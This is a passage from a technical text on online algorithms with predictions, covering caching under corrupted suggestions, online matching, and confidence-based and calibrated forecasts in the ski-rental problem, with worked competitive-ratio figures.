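The first term comes from the chains of mistaken evictions described earlier. A chain ends when the algorithm follows a good suggestion. This happens with probability τ(1 − β) at each eviction, so the chain's expected length is at most 1/(τ(1 − β)). With k = 100 and τ = 0.5, the ratio is at most 4 if every suggestion is good, 8 if half are, and 20.7 if none are. The marking algorithm alone has a bound of 10.4, so the suggestions improve the guarantee if the adversary corrupts fewer than about 61% of them.

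The guarantee also holds for every interval of the run, apart from an additive constant. An algorithm that estimates a predictor's reliability from an early sample lacks this protection if the reliability later changes. Dallot and colleagues leave the estimation to a separate monitor, which can adjust τ during the run.

Dallot and colleagues' results for online matching are weaker. With τ = 0.2, the method guarantees 69% of the optimum with perfect suggestions and 55% with bad ones. Tossing a coin once at the start to decide whether to follow every usable suggestion or ignore them all can guarantee 86% and 55%, though only on average over the toss. The model also counts errors without measuring their size, so a suggestion almost as good as the best one may count as corrupted. They accept this limitation and recommend the model for long sequences of decisions rather than for single decisions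 such as buying skis.

### Setting the threshold from a stated confidence

The parameters κ, σ and τ all express how far a designer trusts a predictor, and nothing in the theory so far says how to choose them. Many predictors report their own uncertainty, which could replace the guess. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, consider forecasts of a range that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. They choose the rule that minimises

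(1 − δ) · consistency + δ · robustness,

the worst expected ratio compatible with the stated confidence. Suppose a forecast puts the ski season above b days. The κ rule's guarantees turn the expression into 1 + (1 − δ)κ + δ/κ, which is smallest at κ = √(δ/(1 − δ)). A confidence of 90% gives κ = 1/3 and an expected ratio of at most 1.6. At 95% the ratio falls to 1.44, which gives a measure of what a more accurate predictor is worth. *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (2026) studies this relationship as a guide to how much training data to collect.

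A range can be too wide to help. If a season will either end before day b/2 or last beyond day 2b, and both outcomes are fairly likely, any range with high confidence must include both. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, instead use the probability v that the season will exceed b days. They assume that the predictor is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the seasons given a probability of 90% exceed b days.

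For v up to 0.8, their rule ignores the forecast and buys on day b. Above 0.8, it buys after b·√((1 − v)/v) days. Buying on day b has an expected ratio of at most 1 + v, because the skier loses only in long seasons. For buying early, the bound is 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)). Both bounds equal 1.8 at v = 0.8, so the guarantee does not jump there, although the purchase time drops from b to b/2. The threshold in TestAndMatch is also the point where the two guarantees are equal.

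The guarantee depends on the predicted probability being right. Suppose the predictor gives a 99% chance of a long season, so the skier buys after 0.1b days and expects a ratio of at most 1.2. If only 80% of seasons with that prediction are long, the expected ratio can reach 3.07, whereas buying on day b would have kept it to 1.8. If the predictor wrongly gives 100%, the skier buys at once and the ratio has no upper limit.

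Shen and colleagues guard against this with a limit α on how far the stated probabilities may be from the true frequencies. With α = 0.1, the algorithm buys after 0.32b days when the stated probability is 99%. The expected ratio is at most 1.35 if the 99% is correct, and at most 1.88 if the true figure is 80%. The ratio in any single season cannot exceed 4.3. The designer must choose α instead of κ, but can estimate α from past forecasts and outcomes.

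That estimate is reliable only while the future resembles the past. The standard method for producing ranges with a stated confidence similarly requires that the order of past and future cases carry no information. Sun and colleagues suggest using many instances of the problem to learn which rule works best for each kind of uncertainty report. The average loss relative to the best choice then shrinks as instances accumulate, even if the stated confidence is wrong, but this does not protect the early instances.

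### The case for two numbers

Consistency and robustness require only a definition of an exact forecast, with no other measure of error and no assumption about how errors arise. Despite their criticism, Elenter and colleagues consider this simplicity an advantage, because even these two figures are hard to establish for many problems.

The way error is measured can decide which algorithm looks best. In caching, some researchers measure errors in the predicted return times, and others count the differences between the predicted and optimal cache contents. Dallot and colleagues warn that an analyst can choose a measure that favours a particular algorithm. Zhao and colleagues add that two curves of performance against error are comparable only if they use the same definition of error, the same scaling and the same benchmark. For θ = 100 and r = 0.08, the smooth selling rule has the best possible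 smoothness among Pareto-optimal rules if error is the difference between the forecast and the peak, but no one has proved this for the ratio of the two.

A designer can accommodate both arguments by setting the required robustness first and using records of past errors only to choose among the rules that meet it. In the ski example, a skier who waits at least 0.32b days and buys by day b keeps the ratio to at most about 4.2 in any season, however wrong the stated probability is.
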